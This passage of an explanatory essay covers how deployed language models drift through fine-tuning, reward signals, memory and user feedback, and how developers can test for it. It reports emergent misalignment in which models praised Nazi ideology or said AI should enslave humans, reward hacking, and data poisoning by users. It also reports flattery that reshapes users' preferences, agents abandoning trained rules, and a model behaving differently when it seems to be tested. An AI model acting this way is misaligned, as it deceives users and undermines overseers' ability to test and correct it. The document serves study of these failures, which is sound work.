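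Mixing examples of refusals into the Alpaca data helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses was 21.8% with 250 examples, 19.7% with 500, and 22.1% with 1,000, which was still about four times the original rate. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training, which used human feedback, was more thorough than showing a model refusals.

The effect isn't confined to these models, which are now old. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports it in Llama-2 and another small open model, Mistral-7B, after training on school mathematics, film-review sentiment and programming. Attempts to get harmful answers succeeded more often after this training, and more often still when the data included some harmful examples. The paper treats this loss of safety as a case of catastrophic forgetting.

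*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations for why refusals are so easily disturbed. Safety training may mostly affect the first few words of a reply. A model that begins with "I can't help with that" will usually go on to refuse, but training on thousands of compliant answers makes a compliant opening more likely. Refusals may also depend on a small fraction of the weights, or the model may tend to return to what it learned from the enormous amount of ordinary text in its training. Features of the new data can matter too, including how closely it resembles the safety examples. A filter that looks for harmful text would miss harmless examples that weaken refusals.

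All these experiments trained models on a fixed set of examples with answers to imitate. Composer's reinforcement learning updates may affect refusals more or less than such training. If Cursor's checks before each release covered only its main measures of success, they could easily miss a loss of caution. Most programmers never ask for malware, so users could keep as many of the model's edits as before even if it had become willing to write malware.

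### A narrow lesson can spread

Training on one kind of task can affect replies that seem unrelated to it. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws but no comments or warnings. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks.

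Its other answers changed too. Asked ordinary questions, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous or illegal advice, or praised Nazi ideology. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned in this sense, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%. The researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

The researchers ran control experiments to find the cause. Training on secure code had no such effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class, so the flawed code alone wasn't enough. The researchers suspect that what the examples imply about the assistant also matters. An assistant that gives people dangerous code without telling them resembles a malicious character, and the model may learn that character along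 with the code.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes later research that supports this explanation. Some researchers found patterns inside models that correspond to such a character and help cause the effect. Others found that training more easily leads a model to adopt a generally bad character than to behave badly in only one kind of task. Harmless data can have a similar effect. In one experiment, training on outdated bird names unexpectedly changed how a model presented itself.

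Emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues observed. Betley and colleagues compared their insecure-code models with models that others had trained to accept harmful requests. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests but behaved badly when asked innocent questions, while the other models accepted them but didn't show the same broad change. A developer who checked only refusals could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

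A developer also can't rely on stopping the training early to avoid misalignment. The researchers tested checkpoints of another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, every ten steps. Models trained on insecure code began to differ from those trained on secure code in their misalignment scores after about 40 steps. They had already begun to differ at the programming task, but they continued to improve at it afterwards, so at no checkpoint had the model fully learned the task without any of the misalignment.

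Other groups reproduced the finding by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and examples of reward hacking. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect varies considerably from one test question to another. Betley and colleagues also got stronger effects when they asked for answers in a format resembling the training data. A single percentage is therefore a poor guide to how often a user would meet the problem.

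*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites a reasonable objection to such experiments from Minder and colleagues, who argue that training only on narrow data is a poor stand-in for full training and that researchers should mix in harmless examples. A product with many users would usually supply such a mixture. Language models also generated most of the harmful datasets. In one study that used incorrect answers written by people, models became broadly misaligned, but much of the misalignment occurred alongside incoherent answers.

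The finding on reward hacking is the most relevant to live learning, because real users can create the conditions for it without meaning harm. Cursor described two hacks in Composer but didn't report that either spread to other behaviour.

### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures far too often. The behaviour spread in deployed models, although the reward for it came from OpenAI's developers, not from users.

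ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including one called "Nerdy". To train this personality, OpenAI rewarded playful language, but the reward unintentionally favoured metaphors with creatures in them. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined, answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin tended to score higher than other answers to the same problem.

OpenAI first noticed ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but this didn't seem especially alarming. After GPT-5.4, staff looked again and found that responses using the Nerdy personality made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". On average, the word appeared about 78 times as often in a Nerdy response as in any other.

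A third of the goblin mentions were in responses to people who hadn't chosen the Nerdy personality. OpenAI compared training samples with and without the Nerdy instructions and found that mentions had risen by nearly the same proportion in both. The company had applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but the behaviour also spread to responses without them.

The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, and the model began to mention goblins more often. OpenAI then used some of the model's answers as examples in later training, which probably made the habit stronger. Its staff found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. They also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

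OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But the reward had already affected GPT-5.5, a later model that never offered the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5 was in training by then and had picked up the habit of using these words, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress it.

The goblin mentions did little harm and were easy to investigate because anyone can count a word. A model that became slightly more contemptuous of poor people, or slightly more willing to exaggerate, might spread that habit in the same way, but counting words would not reveal it.

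Filtering can also fail when the trait isn't tied to obvious words. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a laboratory experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could become misaligned too, although this training used only numbers. If a company reuses a drifting model's answers, checking them for objectionable words may not be enough.

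### Drift without changing the weights

A model's behaviour can also change within a single session, while its weights stay fixed. In *Bad company corrupts good morals*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave several well-known models long, unhappy stories about bullying, betrayal and corruption, then a standard multiple-choice test of moral judgement. Accuracy fell by 12% to 31% on average. First-person stories had a stronger effect than third-person ones.

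The researchers also bought a commercial talking avatar for $245 and connected it to several models. In a counselling session, the counsellor would normally tell a student who describes being mocked to talk to someone they trust. After many gloomy stories, the counsellor might tell the student to stop expecting help from other people. That reply breaks no rule about dangerous content, so an ordinary safety filter would probably let it through.

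Part of the fall in accuracy may come from the length of the stories, since models can perform worse in long sessions whatever the subject. But Yu and colleagues found that the models changed in different ways depending on the subject, which length alone wouldn't explain. Bullying stories mostly made the models more fatalistic and less empathetic, while stories about corruption made them more cynical about institutions.

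Stored memory can carry drift in a model's behaviour into the next session if an assistant summarises an unhappy conversation and loads the summary later. An agent that saves notes about its own work can also drift, depending on which experiences it saves.

For example, suppose a bank's support agent saves a note whenever a customer gives it five stars, and later imitates its notes. Customers give five stars in 90% of the conversations where the agent waives a late fee, and in 45% of the others. At first the agent waives the fee 10% of the time. The share of its notes that describe a waiver will then be

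(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.45) ≈ 18%.

If the agent waives fees at the same rate as in its saved notes, it waives 18% of fees in the next round, then 31%, 47% and 64%. The agent's weights never change. The drift comes from saving only the conversations that pleased customers. Every note is true, so a person reading them one at a time would have no reason to delete any.

Laboratory studies have reported drift of this kind. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that safety training can weaken as agents accumulate memories. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes agents that abandoned rules from their training after repeatedly finding that breaking them brought better results.

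There is much less evidence from live products. OpenAI said that users' stored memories had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it plausible that a system with stored memory could lose its safeguards or become too specialised. They infer this from what happens in long conversations and one-off training, and didn't measure it themselves. One of their hypothetical examples is a medical assistant that learns from many sympathetic conversations and becomes worse at reasoning about patients' privacy.

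They also point out that what a system does affects what it experiences next. If the bank's agent becomes known for waiving fees, more people will ask it to. Those requests strengthen the habit further, and the agent's notes become a worse guide to what ordinary customers want.

### When a few people supply the ratings

The users in the examples so far weren't trying to change the model. Williams and colleagues note that some people might deliberately reward harmful replies to teach the model to give them, which is a form of data poisoning. They didn't test this with malicious users, but their experiment shows that 2% of users can strongly affect how a model treats people like them.

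*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) tested deliberate poisoning in the laboratory. It reports that a single user who could only write prompts and rate the replies changed what a model later told other people, including about matters of fact. This is more concerning than a user spoiling only their own assistant, because those people cannot know where the false answer came from.

A few people's ratings can matter even in a huge service because ratings are spread unevenly across topics, and averaging works best for questions that many people ask. A million people may rate replies in a day, but perhaps only 20 of them ask about a particular small charity. If 15 of those 20 have a grudge against the charity, they are most of the people teaching the model about it, and the other 999,980 won't correct them.

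The 15 people might all belong to a club that sincerely believes the charity is corrupt. Their ratings would look the same as those of 15 customers with good reasons to be dissatisfied, so a developer who discarded every unusual cluster of ratings would also ignore people who know something most users don't.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe in general terms a slower method, in which someone asks a long series of harmless-looking chemistry questions to gradually shift what a learning system will answer. Each question could pass a filter because the danger lies in the sequence. An honest chemistry student might ask many of the same questions.

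## Which changes in a model's values are objectionable?

A change in a model's values is hardest to defend when the only evidence for it is approval that the change itself produced. Whether most other changes are objectionable depends on the reference point used to measure drift, and people can reasonably disagree about what that should be.

Suppose a woman wants to leave her job and open a café, and she discusses the plan with an assistant every week. In January, the assistant points out that her budget leaves out three months' rent. By June, it has learned from her and thousands of other users, and it calls the same plan inspired and doesn't mention the rent. She could judge the June assistant by the developer's published specification, what she wants now, what she would want on reflection, or wider social norms.

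### Four ways to judge the praise

Some developers publish a specification of how their models should behave. If the specification requires the assistant to be honest about a plan's weaknesses, then the assistant has drifted by June, even if every user prefers the new version. OpenAI took a similar view when it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, although people in its trial had seemed to like it. A specification is the most practical of the four reference points because outsiders can read it and test the model against it. But the developer wrote it and can rewrite it, and it may not specify how much praise is too much. People can use it to check whether a company kept its promises, but they need another standard to judge the promises themselves.

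The woman's present preferences matter because it is her café and her money. Her family may already have raised all the doubts she needs to hear. A learning system can also easily measure her preferences from her ratings or how often she comes back. The problem is that she formed them partly while talking to the assistant.

A user who plans to open a café wants encouragement, but she might want a warning about rent if she knew how often new cafés run out of money and had more time to think. Philosophers have long imagined a fully informed, impartial and calm judge of this kind. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, object that real people can't reach such a state, so developers can't ask them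 what they would want in it. Developers have to guess, and could defend almost any product as what users would want if they understood it.

Judging a change in a model's values by social norms takes into account people other than the user. If the café fails, the owner's partner may lose savings and her staff may lose their jobs, though none of them rated the assistant's replies. But norms about frankness vary, and criticism that seems ordinary in one country may seem rude in another. Norms can also be badly wrong, as they were when most people accepted slavery.

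### When an assistant changes what people want

Most methods for aligning AI with human preferences assume those preferences stay fixed. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. An ordinary reward function R(s, a) scores action a in situation s. They instead write R_θ(s, a), where θ is the person's state of mind, including her values, beliefs and moods. The system's actions can change θ, so the same person may score the same reply differently a month later.

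In the café example, suppose the woman starts out wanting candour. In that state she gives honest criticism 1 point and empty praise −2. After a week of praise she wants applause, and then she gives praise 3 points and criticism −3. A week of criticism would make her want candour again. The total score for ten weeks depends on which of her preferences count:

| Preferences that count | Ten weeks of criticism | Ten weeks of praise |
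|---|---|---|
| Those she had at the start | 10 | −20 |
| Those she has each week | 10 | 25 |
| Those she has after being praised | −30 | 30 |

(These numbers are invented, but the structure follows an example by Carroll and colleagues, in which a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist.)

An assistant trained to maximise a user's weekly scores would praise her. Its scores would fall in the first week and recover by the third. She could later say sincerely that the assistant had improved, but her approval can't justify the change, because the change helped cause it. If such approval were enough, a company would be entitled to change its users in any way that made them like the product.

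Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods have this flaw. Recommender systems that maximise clicks resemble the second row of the table, since they count whatever a person wants at each moment. The usual form of RLHF is closer to the third row, because people judge a reply after it may have persuaded or flattered them.

Relying on a user's starting preferences can hold her to preferences she no longer has, even though it looks safer. If she wanted praise when she first opened the app, a system that served that preference would keep praising her even if she later came to want candour. Collecting new feedback wouldn't necessarily help, because a person who has had months of praise may ask for more. Retraining every few hours could therefore repeat the same mistake many times.

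Serving someone's starting preferences can also make them miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

Developers could instead train the system to consider only the near future. In the café example, a system that looked two weeks ahead would stick to criticism, which earns 2 points, while praise earns 1. But some kinds of influence bring an immediate reward and do harm later. Clickbait gets clicks right away but gradually erodes readers' trust in a site, so a system that considers only the near future would choose it.

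Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences count, and find that each either allows influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be useful. One of their proposals accepts a system's behaviour only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as no influence. Here that rules out praise, because the version of the woman who wants candour would always object.

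The most difficult example concerns Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, yet many people would approve of the trainer and object to the system that shows Bob conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the scores alone may not determine which influence is acceptable.

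So a developer needs evidence from outside the scores. For the café plan, one useful check is to submit good and bad plans and compare the replies, to see whether the assistant's praise still depends on the plan. If the woman has added the missing rent and the assistant praises her for it, the change is harmless. If it would praise any budget, she can no longer learn anything from its praise, however much she enjoys it. There is no equally simple test for changes in a model's politics or sense of humour.

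### Could a model and its users mislead each other?

Social norms would be a poor reference point if the model could change them too. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that models learn beliefs from people, repeat them with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs from people again. They hypothesize that this loop eventually makes a population confident of something false and hard to persuade otherwise.

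The mechanism is double counting. Suppose the woman tells the assistant that cafés near schools always do well. The assistant learns this from her and others like her, and later tells her the same thing. She takes it as independent confirmation and becomes more confident, and the assistant then learns from her added confidence, even though no one has checked any café's accounts.

Qiu and colleagues model this with N participants, one of which is the language model and the rest its users. Each user keeps gathering some evidence of their own. Let λ₁ be the weight that the model gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the model's, where a weight of 1 means taking the other's stated belief at face value. If

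(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

the probability that their beliefs settle on the truth is zero. Otherwise it is one. With 100 users, the two weights need only be slightly above 0.1. A large user base doesn't automatically meet the condition, however, because people may give less weight to an opinion drawn from a huge crowd.

A private copy would have only one user, so N − 1 is 1 and the product of the two weights would have to exceed 1. If the woman gives the assistant's opinion a weight of 0.8, the assistant would have to give hers a weight of more than 1.25, which it could do if it learned to defer to her.

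The researchers also ran a simulation with 100 agents played by GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model. The agents held opinions on a topic such as whether population decline is good for future generations. They repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which formed its view by reading theirs. On all four topics tested, the group ended up near one extreme. No weights changed in the simulation, and the researchers told the agents how far to trust the authority, so the result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show that people behave this way.

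For evidence from real use, Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts in users' messages in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website. They concentrated on morality, politics and religion. If their hypothesis is right, variety should fall over time, and fall faster whenever a model version trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

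On these topics, variety declined among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend did turn downward at all three version changes the researchers could study, although one of these results depended on how they measured variety. When they followed the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain what caused the drops. Something else may have changed at the same time. People may also have started using the chatbot for different tasks, so a fall in variety doesn't show that their beliefs changed, let alone became false. These were periodic releases, so the study can't show whether faster updates would make the problem worse.

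### The case for letting values change

Freezing the model would break this loop, because the model would then give users' beliefs zero weight. But freezing would also preserve any original values that are mistaken or out of date. If the January assistant was too harsh on plans from people who write imperfect English, some of the extra praise by June was a correction.

Adaptation can particularly help people who were poorly represented in the original training data. Hatherley and Sparrow make this argument about medical software in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*. A diagnostic system trained mostly on one population may work poorly for a minority, and a copy that keeps learning from a particular hospital's patients can become better at diagnosing them. A single model for everyone may work well only for the largest group, or for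 no group.

An assistant could have the same kind of gap, with a lot of information about raising money from investors but very little about savings clubs, in which neighbours pay into a common fund and take turns borrowing from it. If the woman planned to pay for her café this way, an assistant that was no longer being updated might keep warning her against a method her community has used for decades. Learning from people who use savings clubs would make the assistant more encouraging and more accurate.

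This is a strong reason to let models learn, but not to let them learn from approval alone. The assistant in this example improves because users supply facts that its training lacked, and a developer can check those facts. Learning can still go wrong if the people who give feedback aren't the ones who were neglected in training. A shared model might improve for its most active users and get worse for everyone else.

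### Changes over time and between copies

People also build habits around an assistant, and even a good change can disrupt those habits. Hatherley and Sparrow distinguish two ways an adaptive medical system can become inconsistent. In diachronic evolution, one system changes over time, so a doctor who enters the same symptoms in March and June may get different diagnoses. In synchronic variation, copies of the system learn from different patients and become different from each other, so two hospitals may get different diagnoses for the same symptoms on the same day.

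Both kinds of variation complicate patients' consent. Hatherley and Sparrow don't think doctors usually have to describe every tool that informs their advice. But if an adaptive system helps deliver a treatment, such as robotic surgery, a patient who returns a year later may face different risks from the first time. Standard information about the treatment would no longer be enough, and the manufacturer may be unable to say what risks the current version carries.

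Variation between copies also raises a problem of equal treatment. One hospital's copy might stop improving while others continue to, or it might develop a bias that the others lack. Hospitals could prevent this by training one shared model while each keeps its patients' records on its own computers, a technique called federated learning. But that brings back the risk that the model serves the majority best. Hatherley and Sparrow see no neutral choice, because consistency may further disadvantage patients who were already badly served.

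Chatbot developers face the same choice between shared and private learning. Suppose the woman and her neighbour each ask about the same lease, and private memory leads the assistant to warn one and congratulate the other. Some differences are reasonable, such as giving the neighbour shorter answers if he or she has asked for them. It is harder to justify warning only the person who takes criticism well, since the other may need the warning more. Williams and colleagues found a disturbing version of this in simulations, where a model treated vulnerable users worse than everyone else.

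Some of this argument doesn't carry over from medicine. A doctor can question a strange diagnosis before it affects the patient, but a chatbot usually advises its users directly. Doctors can also often find out later whether a diagnosis was right, while there may never be a correct answer about how encouraging an assistant should be. And most conversations with a chatbot aren't treatment, so requiring a surgeon's standard of consent for each one would be excessive. The parallel is stronger for reliance, because doctors and chatbot users both learn from experience when to trust a system, and an update can make that experience misleading.

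### Why did the answer change?

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) calls one part of this problem update opacity. It occurs when even experts inspecting a system can't tell why its current version gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. An explanation of the current output doesn't solve this. The woman may understand why the assistant responds favorably to her café in June and still not know why it expressed doubts in January.

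The reason matters because she has to decide which answer to believe. The newer one may be better informed, or it may come from a model that has learned to please her. Hatherley worries that people will trust a system just because it is up to date, or because they are too tired to investigate. He cites research on teams of people and AI systems in which performance dropped after an update and recovered once people had learned when to trust the new version. If the model changes every five hours, people may never have enough time to learn this.

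*What Lies Beneath?* (2025) notes that developers often make such updates silently, or with little explanation, because it is impractical to test a new model on every specialised task.

Hatherley argues that changes of mind are less of a problem in human experts than in a widely used system, because people can usually explain why their advice has changed, small changes in what they know rarely produce large changes in their judgement, and a single expert affects far fewer decisions. He accepts that experts also change their minds without explaining why, and that this can cause trouble. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, doctors lost confidence in official advice on protective equipment because it kept changing for no clear reason.

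The first of these replies needs some adjustment for chatbots. Hatherley had in mind systems that only produce a diagnosis, whereas the woman can ask her assistant why its answer changed. The assistant will probably give a fluent explanation, but the June model usually has no access to the January weights. The explanation may therefore be invented, and a plausible but false one could be worse than none.

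Hatherley considers several remedies, including an "update card" that developers could issue with each new version to describe changes in its accuracy, biases and training data. He thinks this would be impractical for a system that changed every other day, and Composer changed several times a day. The cards would also describe the model in general, so they wouldn't explain why the assistant stopped mentioning the rent.

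Developers could also limit how much an update disrupts what users have learned. The compatibility score measures how many of the old version's correct answers survive:

compatibility = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right).

Suppose the old version gets 80 of 100 cases right and the new one gets 85, but the new one fails on 10 of the original 80. Accuracy has improved, but compatibility is only 70/80, or 87.5%. Users now get wrong answers in ten cases where they had learned to trust the system. Hatherley points out that insisting on high compatibility tends to reduce the gain from updating. Calculating the score also requires agreement about which answers are correct, and doctors don't have that agreement even for a condition as serious as sepsis.

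He suggests that systems simple enough for people to understand may often be best for high-stakes decisions, at least until better remedies exist. That is sensible advice for a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool, but nobody can build a general chatbot that simple today.

### Replika and GPT-4o

Some people rely on a model for company as well as information. The best-known reactions to a changed chatbot show how much a change can matter, although those changes came from deliberate company decisions rather than learning from users.

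Replika is an app that gives each user an AI companion, and about half of its users have a romantic relationship with theirs. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered its developer to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company then removed erotic role play for all users. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied, "let's change the subject". Users described heartbreak and rejection, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

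For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues surveyed users and compared forum posts from before and after the update. Active users reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology. The researchers found signs of mourning and worse mental health after the update. They attribute this to identity discontinuity, the feeling that the original companion is gone and a different one has replaced it.

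The survey of closeness had only 101 participants, all from Reddit groups devoted to Replika, and the researchers don't claim that their samples represent people in general. Some users had also lost a feature they had paid for, which would annoy any product's customers. But the researchers expected similar reactions if a companion merely became colder, and real-time learning could make it colder without anyone at the company deciding that it should.

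Users reacted similarly to the retirement of GPT-4o, a general assistant. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. OpenAI removed it, restored it after users protested, and then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

Users campaigned to keep GPT-4o under the hashtag #keep4o. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a Japanese user describes the old model as "like a friend of my heart" and reports crying all morning. Other users called its successors "cold" and "soulless", according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026).

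But the campaign was about more than affection. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of emotional attachment in 402 of 1,482 posts (about 27%). Many users objected that they had built their work around GPT-4o, or that paying customers should be able to choose their tools. Wu used a language model to help analyse 61,846 posts and found a similar mixture of attachment, doubts about the replacement and objections to how OpenAI had made the decision. People who post under such a hashtag mostly want to keep the model, so neither study shows what a typical ChatGPT user thought.

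In this dispute, the developer's standards conflicted with users' present preferences. OpenAI said that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o, and one of its employees publicly called the old model "insufficiently aligned". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its retirement. If so, their protests are partly an effect of the model, like the café owner's approval in June.

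That is a reason to give the protests less weight as evidence that GPT-4o was good for people, but not to ignore them. A company that dismissed every complaint from an attached user would never have to answer to the people it affected most. Someone's grief is no less painful because a product encouraged the attachment, and a user who says that a change disrupted her work is reporting a harm, whatever she feels about the model.

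Companies therefore owe these users some care in how they make a change, even when the change is right. They can give notice, keep both versions running for a while, and let people take their stored memories with them. They don't have to keep every model forever, since old versions cost money to run and some may be harmful. Replika's reversal and OpenAI's first reversal show that companies can temporarily bring back an earlier version if they still have it.

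A continuously updated model would make even this kind of protest difficult. The #keep4o campaigners had a named model to defend and a date to object to, but a user whose assistant changed slightly every few hours would have neither. GPT-4o already had part of this problem, because OpenAI kept updating it while it was in service. Wu notes that the last fixed version available to software developers dates from November 2024, so they have no dated copy of the later version that people were campaigning to keep.

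## How can a model that keeps changing be tested and kept within limits?

A developer can test a changing model by saving one version as a fixed reference and comparing every later version with it. This can work for a single shared model that changes a few times a day, if the developer can run enough test prompts. It is much harder for millions of private copies that each learn from a different person. Researchers have proposed methods for testing these copies, but so far they have not tried them out.

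### How a test result expires

In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Fazl Barez describes an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, that learns from its users for six months. Before release, testers find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security flaws, and writes secure code by default, but these results apply only to the weights it had when it was tested.

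CodeBot could become harder to keep safe even if no one attacks it. It gets better at exploiting vulnerabilities by learning from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. Other users object when it refuses a request, and explain that they are testing their own systems. Many of them are telling the truth and are happier when CodeBot helps, so training on their satisfaction makes it refuse less often. CodeBot may also become more cautious whenever a prompt looks like a test, in which case later tests would show only how it behaves when tested.

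Testing more often creates a problem because, as Barez points out, a model that learns from the tests may learn to pass them without becoming safer. A developer can switch learning off during its own tests, but this is harder for outside testers who use the public product like anyone else.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is "loss of certification", not the computing it requires. A released model's test reports, security reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of weights. More thorough testing before release can't remove the problem. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved that questioning a model from outside, however extensively, can't guarantee its behaviour after an update, although they had to build special models in the laboratory to demonstrate this.

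### Which version should a new one be compared with?

Cursor tests each Composer checkpoint for significant regressions before releasing it. How much such a test catches depends on what the developer compares the checkpoint with.

Suppose a coding model refuses 90% of requests for malware on 1 June, and its developer accepts any checkpoint that is at most 0.1 percentage points worse than the last one. With a new checkpoint every five hours, the developer releases 144 in 30 days. Every one of them could pass while the refusal rate falls by

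144 × 0.1 = 14.4 percentage points,

to 75.6%. The developer would also struggle to see any single step. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a drop from 90% to 89.9% takes about 1.4 million prompts per version, but detecting a drop from 90% to 75.6% takes only about 100. Comparing each checkpoint with the 1 June version is therefore both safer and cheaper.

Drug researchers call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for diagnostic software, tracking sensitivity (the share of sick people the software identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). Each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 percentage points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one it lowered. The approval rule tolerated a loss of up to 5 points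 on one measure if the other improved, so each update looked acceptable. But every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. When the rule compared updates only with the last approved version, the software ended up significantly worse than the original on both measures.

Comparing updates only with the first version can also fail to catch a later decline. In another simulation, the software improved for 15 rounds and then alternately got worse and better. The rule that compared updates with the first version performed about as badly as approving everything, presumably because a version could lose most of the improvement and still look acceptable beside the original. Feng and colleagues controlled the decline by requiring each update to be acceptable when compared with every previously approved version. A developer with hundreds of checkpoints could approximate this by comparing each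 update with the original and the best version so far.

These guarantees assume that the data stay much the same over time, as *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out. In a learning loop they may not, because people change what they ask as the model changes. *RADE* (2026) therefore recommends testing each update on a permanent set of requests and also on a fresh set. It measures drift between one version and the next as

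D = P[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)],

where x is a request and gₜ(x) is what version t does with it, such as answering, declining or passing it to a person. A developer can calculate the same number against a fixed reference.

Suppose a new version answers 20 of 1,000 requests that the old one refused, and refuses 20 that the old one answered. The refusal rate is unchanged, but D, the share of requests that switched between answered and refused, is 40/1,000, or 4%, and the developer has 40 requests to inspect. Some of the changes may be improvements. D also misses answers that get worse without becoming refusals, such as one that used to give a safe dose of a medicine and now gives a dangerous one.

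### How many prompts does a test need?

Rare harms require large tests. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 1% of test prompts, and its developer wants to know if an update raises this to 1.5%. With 100 prompts, either version would probably give only a harmful reply or two, so the developer couldn't tell them apart. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of prompts. If the two versions' answers are uncorrelated, each version needs

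n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.01(0.99) + 0.015(0.985)] / 0.005² ≈ 7,750.

The test is two-sided, meaning it looks for a rise or a fall, and the 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size.

A developer that releases a checkpoint every five hours would have to generate and grade about 37,200 replies a day to look for this one kind of harm. It would also get about seven false alarms from 144 checkpoints that hadn't changed. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but require more prompts.

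Better test design can reduce the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two versions of a model. Giving both versions the same questions helps if they tend to fail on the same ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that the randomness in a model's answers usually affects the results more than the choice of questions, so asking each question many times and averaging the results can reveal differences several times smaller than asking once can.

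Related questions increase the margin of error, because ten rewordings of one malware request provide less information than ten different requests. On one reading test, Miller found that accounting for related questions roughly tripled the margin of error. The tester would need about nine times as many questions to make up for this.

If the harm affects only a small group, a random sample also has to be much larger. When the group makes up 2% of users, the developer needs about 387,500 random conversations to include 7,750 from that group.

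### When a model's answers hide the change

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) designed a test of drift that includes this kind of error analysis. He first gave an unchanged model the same questions twice to measure how much its answers vary by chance. Kaplan notes that in the 2023 comparison of ChatGPT versions, a single version's answers to the same questions disagreed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7% in another. A D of 4% could therefore be due to chance alone.

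Kaplan then trained two small open models on answers to 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. Kaplan asked it 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether it would take more resources or influence than its task required. The table shows how much less often it gave the acceptable answer than a version trained only on correct medical advice did.

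| Harmful share of training answers | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points |
| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points |

At 75%, the model looked unchanged with reasoning on but was 30 points worse with it off. Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a developer who tests only one setting could approve a checkpoint that behaves badly in the other. An overall score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run, Kaplan's average across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change, although two of them clearly did.

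Even a careful test can miss changes if it is small. Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of at least about 11 to 23 percentage points. A developer who reports "no change" should also report how large a change the test could have missed.

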